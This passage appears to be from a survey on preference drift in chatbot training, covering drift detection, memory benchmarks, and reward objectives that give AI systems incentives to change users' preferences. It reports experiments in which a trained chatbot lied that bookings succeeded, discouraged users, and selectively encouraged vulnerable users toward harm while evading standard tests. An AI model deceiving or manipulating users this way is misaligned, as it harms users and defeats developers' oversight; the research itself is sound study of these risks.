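where $\mu$ is the predicted rating, $\varepsilon$ is the recent average error for that user, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about that kind of reply, and $c$ is a constant. When predictions are accurate, the second term is small and the system simply picks the reply it expects the user to like most. When a rating is further from the prediction than usual for that user, the system raises its uncertainty about replies with similar features and leaves the rest alone. It then tries more replies of that kind and relearns what the user thinks of them.

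They tested it on PRISM, the dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. To simulate a change, they inverted all the ratings of half the users, so a user's favourite reply became their least favourite. After ten passes through the data, the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Always picking the best reply | 0.875 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
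| Learning from ratings, always picking the predicted favourite | 0.601 |
| Learning only from a recent window | 0.560 |
| Picking at random | 0.542 |
| Never updating after the change | 0.541 |

When nobody's ratings changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and always picking the predicted favourite scored 0.684, so selective forgetting cost almost nothing.

PEARL's advantage over the recent window is less impressive than it looks. Even the longest window held only 1,000 ratings from a pool of more than 1,300 users, an average of less than one per user. The advantage also didn't appear immediately. After one pass through the conversations with half the users inverted, PEARL was no better than always picking the predicted favourite, and with a quarter inverted it was 1.3 points worse. The experiment repeated the same conversations ten times, which real users don't do.

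The test also doesn't match the motivation, because inverting all of a user's ratings reverses everything that user cares about, including accuracy. The results are therefore better evidence that a system can detect which users have changed than that it can separate a user's changed preferences from unchanged ones.

Other systems also wait for evidence of a change before updating. Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, keep a running total of how surprising a user's recent conversations are. Each new batch adds its surprise $u_t$ to the total, which can't fall below zero:

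$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + u_t)$$

The system updates when the running total of surprise reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and four batches have surprises of 1, −0.5, 1.5 and 1.2. The running total is then 1, 0.5, 2 and 3.2, so the system updates after the fourth batch. A single odd conversation usually won't trigger an update, but a shock that lasts for weeks will. *SPRInG* (2026) found that users' behaviour shifted by more than its ordinary random variation and that the shifts grew over time. It also updates selectively, and this did better than standard continual-training methods.

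Continuing to train an existing model on new labels alone also risks making it forget preferences that haven't changed. Developers can check for this with the method in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), which trains a model on one set of preferences and then on another, and tests it on both after each stage.

Changing the weights of preference labels may also have little effect on a model's stances. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on two popular preference datasets barely changed models' stances on topics such as abortion. The models had acquired those stances earlier, from the example answers used in supervised training. A developer who updates the labels but keeps example answers from 2022 may therefore get a chatbot whose advice still reflects those older answers.

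### Assistants that track one user's preferences

An assistant with a record of past conversations faces the same problem with a single user. It has old and new evidence about what the user wants and must decide which still applies. Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that assistants do this badly unless the user tells them that a preference has changed.

Li and colleagues used their 13-week survey to design HorizonBench, a benchmark with 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. In one case, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion starts to prefer direct advice after becoming a chief executive, but never says so. For each question, the assistant must choose among five replies. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

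The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had removed questions that other models could answer without the history. When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly. They were 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both differences are small, so most of the errors occur because the models have trouble finding or applying any preference in a long history.

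A further test on 200 questions gives clearer evidence that models fail to update when a user's preferences change. Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. Search tools designed to find relevant passages made the models tested with them less accurate, because a conversation about a new job, for example, doesn't mention the preference that the job changed.

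An assistant shouldn't necessarily make such inferences more readily. Only 17.5% of events in the researchers' survey changed people's related preferences, so an assistant that assumed a new preference after every promotion or house move would usually be wrong. Asking the user is safer, and the effect of the added sentence shows how much the answer could help.

Other benchmarks test similar failures. *STALE* (2026) checks whether an assistant notices that new information has made an old memory invalid when nothing explicitly links the two. In *When Context Changes* (2026), users stated their new preference explicitly and later mentioned the old one as a past preference. Moving the mention of the old preference closer to the question raised the share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7% for a small Qwen model, while GPT-4o, a larger model, gave no outdated answers.

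Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as whether it should ask before sending a message. Four simulated users, based on television characters, each had 99 sessions over four months and changed five preferences along the way. The researchers gave credit only if the assistant made the right choice both before and after a change:

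| Assistant's memory | Right before and after the change |
|---|---|
| None | 11.2% |
| Three systems that search past conversations | 10.8–15.0% |
| A file of notes that it reads every time | 25.4% |
| Told the current preference | 98.3% |

An assistant that always behaves the same way can't be right both times, so a low score without memory is expected. Random guessing is a better comparison. It picks the right setting about 45% of the time in this benchmark, and it would be right both times at least 20% of the time if the changed preferences had a typical number of options, so the notes helped only a little. The notes also led assistants to apply a work preference to the user's personal life, or the reverse. In two cases the researchers examined closely, every system had stored the user's objection, but the search tools didn't find it when the assistant needed it.

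### Matching the treatment to the cause

The developer can compare treatments by using each to train a model on labels up to the end of 2025, then checking which model best predicts the labels from 2026. This is a reasonable way to choose $\gamma$ or a cut-off, but it favours whichever treatment follows the newest labels most closely, even if those labels reflect a passing shock or a chatbot's influence. The developer should therefore use the anchor items, repeated questions and other tests to find the likely cause of the change in labels before choosing a treatment.

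A single value of $\gamma$ may not suit every question in a dataset. For example, school bans may have changed the smartphone labels while the labels on condolence letters stayed the same.

| Likely cause of the change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Unstable answers | Pool labels of all ages and use noise-robust training |
| Different raters | Keep the old labels and weight each round to the same target population |
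| Changed circumstances | Keep the old labels and give the model the circumstances of each one |
| Rising standards | Compare only replies that raters judged at about the same time |
| A temporary shock | Keep the old labels at full weight and repeat the question before retraining |
| Pressure to hide a view | Replace the affected labels with private ones, whatever their age |
| Influence from AI | Keep labels from before the influence at full weight and review the new ones before training on them |
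| A lasting change of mind that the developer has decided to follow | Discount or drop old labels on the affected questions only |

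## Training systems that can influence preferences

Developers who handle old preference labels correctly still can't rely on new ones if the system changes the preferences of the people who supply them. One model's influence on people can pass to the next model by accident, but training can also reward a system for changing what people want.

Suppose parents with no firm view of phones give a chatbot's advice a thumbs-up 60% of the time, while parents who have become afraid of phones give further warnings a thumbs-up 90% of the time. A chatbot trained to maximize approval over many conversations would score higher if it frightened parents early on. Their later approval would be sincere, so new labels would show high satisfaction. Labels from parents who never used the chatbot would be less affected, though some of them will have heard the same warnings from friends.

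### A decision process with changing preferences

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $S$ that the world can be in, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R$ that scores each step. The goal of training is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function is fixed, so no action can alter it.

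Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) as

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of mental states the person could be in, and each mental state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. A mental state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, since labels don't separate them. The transition rule becomes

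$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each reward function scores every possible step, including steps that happen after the person has changed. Someone can therefore object now to what a system will show them next year, even if they will enjoy it by then.

The total reward for a plan of $H$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

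and the developer has to decide which $\theta$ to use at each step. An ordinary MDP can represent any such decision once the developer has made it, but can't say which one to make.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. He scores the system's actions as follows:

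| | System exposes Bob | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Altered Bob | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system adds up rewards as Bob feels them, so that $\theta$ is his mental state at the start of each step. The first exposure scores −100 because original Bob judges it, and each later one scores +100:

| Steps in the plan | Always do nothing | Always expose |
|---|---|---|
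| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that plans one or two steps ahead doesn't change Bob's preferences, but one that plans three steps ahead gains by changing them. Under his original preferences, Bob would have scored those three exposures at −300.

The switch at three steps depends on the rewards chosen for the example. If altered Bob valued exposure at +50, changing him would increase the total reward only in plans of four or more steps, and at +10 or less it would never do so. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified class of problems with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the changed person can give a higher average reward per step than the unchanged person, then every best plan includes the change once the plan is long enough. This holds however large the initial loss of reward is, because the loss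 occurs only once.

Original Bob could give exposure a much lower score to reflect how much he hates the idea, but altered Bob could then raise his own score, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding their scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both.

That assumption can produce a result that nobody wants. In another example, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, the person scores them at 25 and 20, and so still prefers inaction. Yet over two steps, influence followed by inaction scores 0 + 25 = 25, while two steps of inaction score only 5 + 5 = 10. The system gains by influencing the person because this raises the scores the person gives afterward.

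Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy under it makes the person's preferences develop differently than if the system had done nothing. The definition does not require intent. A system rewarded only for acting at random would meet it if those random actions changed people's preferences.

Influence isn't always bad. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Her case has the same scores and transitions as Bob's, but many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A rule based only on those numbers must treat both cases the same way, so the developer has to judge which change is legitimate on other grounds.

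### When the initial preferences decide

The developer could avoid rewarding a change in Bob by scoring every step with his initial preferences, $\theta_0$. This protects Bob's original preferences. But if the developer first measures his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the highest-scoring policy is to keep exposing him to conspiracy theories, and to convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring again later may not help, because Bob will say he wants to stay as he is.

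A system can also lock in preferences by keeping people away from experiences that might change them. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player comes to enjoy whichever task they do. If the player initially cares about delivering finished dishes, a robot that optimises those preferences has a reason to stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot, even though this task would help the team, because the player might start to like it.

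Optimising initial preferences can also push someone into a life they come to dislike. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless his AI assistant motivates him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it and scores each further step at −10. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there. It would do the same if he scored each step at −1,000, because it ignores his later scores. An assistant that maximised the sum of the scores Derek gives at the time of each step would leave him alone, although the same objective ruins Bob.

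### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, two of which they propose themselves: constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it gets right | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The person living through a moment judges it | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores, as with Bob |
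| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores earlier objections, and favours changing Bob even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Gives no credit for making later preferences easier to satisfy | Can lock preferences in, or make Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each moment without the system | Allows for ordinary development | Can't aim for improvement beyond that, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
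| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, using only policies that leave their preferences to develop naturally | Rules out influence on preferences | Rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Removes the incentive for influence that pays off later | Can still favour harmful influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
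| Privileged reward | One chosen mental state, such as an ideally informed one | Works well if the choice is right | Someone must make the choice, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every mental state the person could reach | Leaves none of them worse off than inaction would | Often permits only inaction |

Existing training methods resemble some of these objectives. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time is close to using real-time reward. Ordinary RLHF resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because a rater judges the reply after reading all of it. By then, flattery or a confident tone may already have swayed the rater. If the whole reply counts as one step, RLHF looks more like myopic reward.

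These matches rely on strong simplifying assumptions, such as that the system can infer each person's mental state from the situation. In practice, a reward model trained on pooled labels favors a blend of mental states that nobody deliberately chose.

### Why a shorter planning horizon is not enough

A short planning horizon removes some incentives to influence preferences, which is why Bob is safe from a system that plans only two steps ahead. A system can't learn a strategy that takes ten steps if its training covers only five, and it gains nothing by giving up reward now for reward that arrives after its plan ends.

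But a short horizon also leaves out delayed harms. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that optimizes only for the next step will choose the headline, while one that optimizes over more steps can take the lost trust into account. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon also lets a system discover harmful strategies that take more time to work, such as building a habit that the user finds hard to break.

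The incentive to change a person's preferences can appear and then disappear as a system plans further ahead. In one constructed case, changing the person is a losing strategy for plans of 2 to 5 steps and a winning one for plans of 6 to 15 steps. From 16 steps, it is a losing strategy again because the altered person's scores decline over time. A developer who tested only plans of 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive at either length and could wrongly conclude that a 10-step plan was safe.

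It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a video site chooses each video by predicting how long the user will keep watching that session. The site optimises one choice at a time, but each prediction depends on the rest of the session. If the site repeatedly retrains on the results and its predictions become accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system that planned the whole session. Similarly, a developer who scored each chatbot reply by whether the user still subscribed a month later would in effect be using a one-month horizon.

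### Requiring every possible self to approve

ParetoUD combines two requirements. The first is unambiguous desirability, which means that every reward function the person could come to have must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ when every step is scored using $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. The system must also choose a Pareto-efficient policy, meaning no other permitted policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

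This rule resembles Pettigrew's test, which requires people to endorse an influence both before and after it happens, but extends it to every self the system could bring about. The rule works when those selves agree about what is bad. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all rate being stuck as the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career, though the rule doesn't determine which.

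The rule permits only inaction for Bob. By original Bob's scoring, each exposure is 110 points worse than doing nothing, and his objection is enough to block it. Diana's scores are the same, so under the rule she also keeps scrolling on her phone. A more persuasive system may face more vetoes, since it can bring about more mental states and the person in each one must approve. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, the developer should ask whether to build the system at all.

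Inaction is also hard to define. A recommender system has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that treating popular news as the "inaction" option in their clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary. A chatbot's refusal to answer the smartphone question can also affect the parent, who may then ask a worse source.

How often the rule would block everything depends on how strongly people's possible selves disagree. The examples can't show this, because Carroll and colleagues chose scores that seemed plausible to them rather than measuring anyone's. The examples therefore prove that each objective can fail, but not that it usually will. Whatever the exact scores, optimising initial preferences ignores later unhappiness, and scores alone aren't enough to distinguish Bob from Diana.

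The model also assumes that the system knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. Developers would have to estimate both. Carroll and colleagues argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, since choosing an objective remains difficult even with perfect information.

### A test with simulated users

Hand-made examples also can't show whether a model would learn a harmful strategy through training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, in conversations where the chatbot replied only once or twice.

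In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of going. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and it learned to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users likely to reward such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues in their background, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this chatbot and the original model. Developers should therefore test how a chatbot treats users who resemble the most easily influenced ones,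 rather than rely on average results.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour only partly succeeded. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task it stopped only the false confirmations. The chatbot still steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

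The experiment is good evidence that training can find and exploit weaknesses in feedback, but not that real people have those weaknesses, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues argue that training could produce this behavior even if only a small minority of real users had such weaknesses. The experiment also provides little evidence about changing preferences, since the vulnerable therapy users already wanted what the chatbot encouraged. The setting closest to Bob's involved undecided users asking whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to make them more likely to try it, but the researchers assumed, unrealistically by their own account, that these users would enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly.

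The results support the claim that short horizons don't remove every incentive to influence people, but they don't show whether longer horizons make influence worse. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

### Setting a budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran respond directly to Carroll and colleagues. They argue that ParetoUD is so conservative that it would often recommend inaction in practice, and that a developer should limit influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They compare the person's expected mental state under the system's policy $\pi$ with that under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

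$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \leq B, \qquad \Delta_t \leq \delta_{\max}$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between the two, $B$ is the total budget, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap allowed at any step. Suppose 62% of a chatbot's users would favour the permissive smartphone reply under the baseline, but only 57% favour it with the chatbot. If this 5-point gap lasts for 12 monthly steps, it uses 60 points of the budget.

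Kanwal and Tran's requirement that changes hold up on reflection is a weak safeguard for Bob, because he endorses the change once it has happened. Their requirement of good evidence could protect him if the conspiracy theories are false, but the scores in Carroll and colleagues' example don't record whether they are.

The choice of baseline can also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor rather than inaction. By the same reasoning, a developer could compare Diana's AI trainer with a human trainer, who would also nudge her, and Bob's system with one that shows him no conspiracy theories. The result then depends largely on the baseline, and choosing one is still a judgement about which influence is acceptable.

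As written, the budget compares averages, so a chatbot that is equally likely to push a parent towards either extreme could score zero for influence. Kanwal and Tran present the formulas as a sketch. They do not specify the distance measure, the baseline or the size of the budget, and they report no experiments.

A developer could still estimate the gap by randomly giving users the baseline or new version of the chatbot and asking both groups the same anchor items several months later. Detecting a 5-point gap on one item would take about 1,500 users in each group. If users in the two groups talk to one another, the measured gap will probably understate the chatbot's influence.
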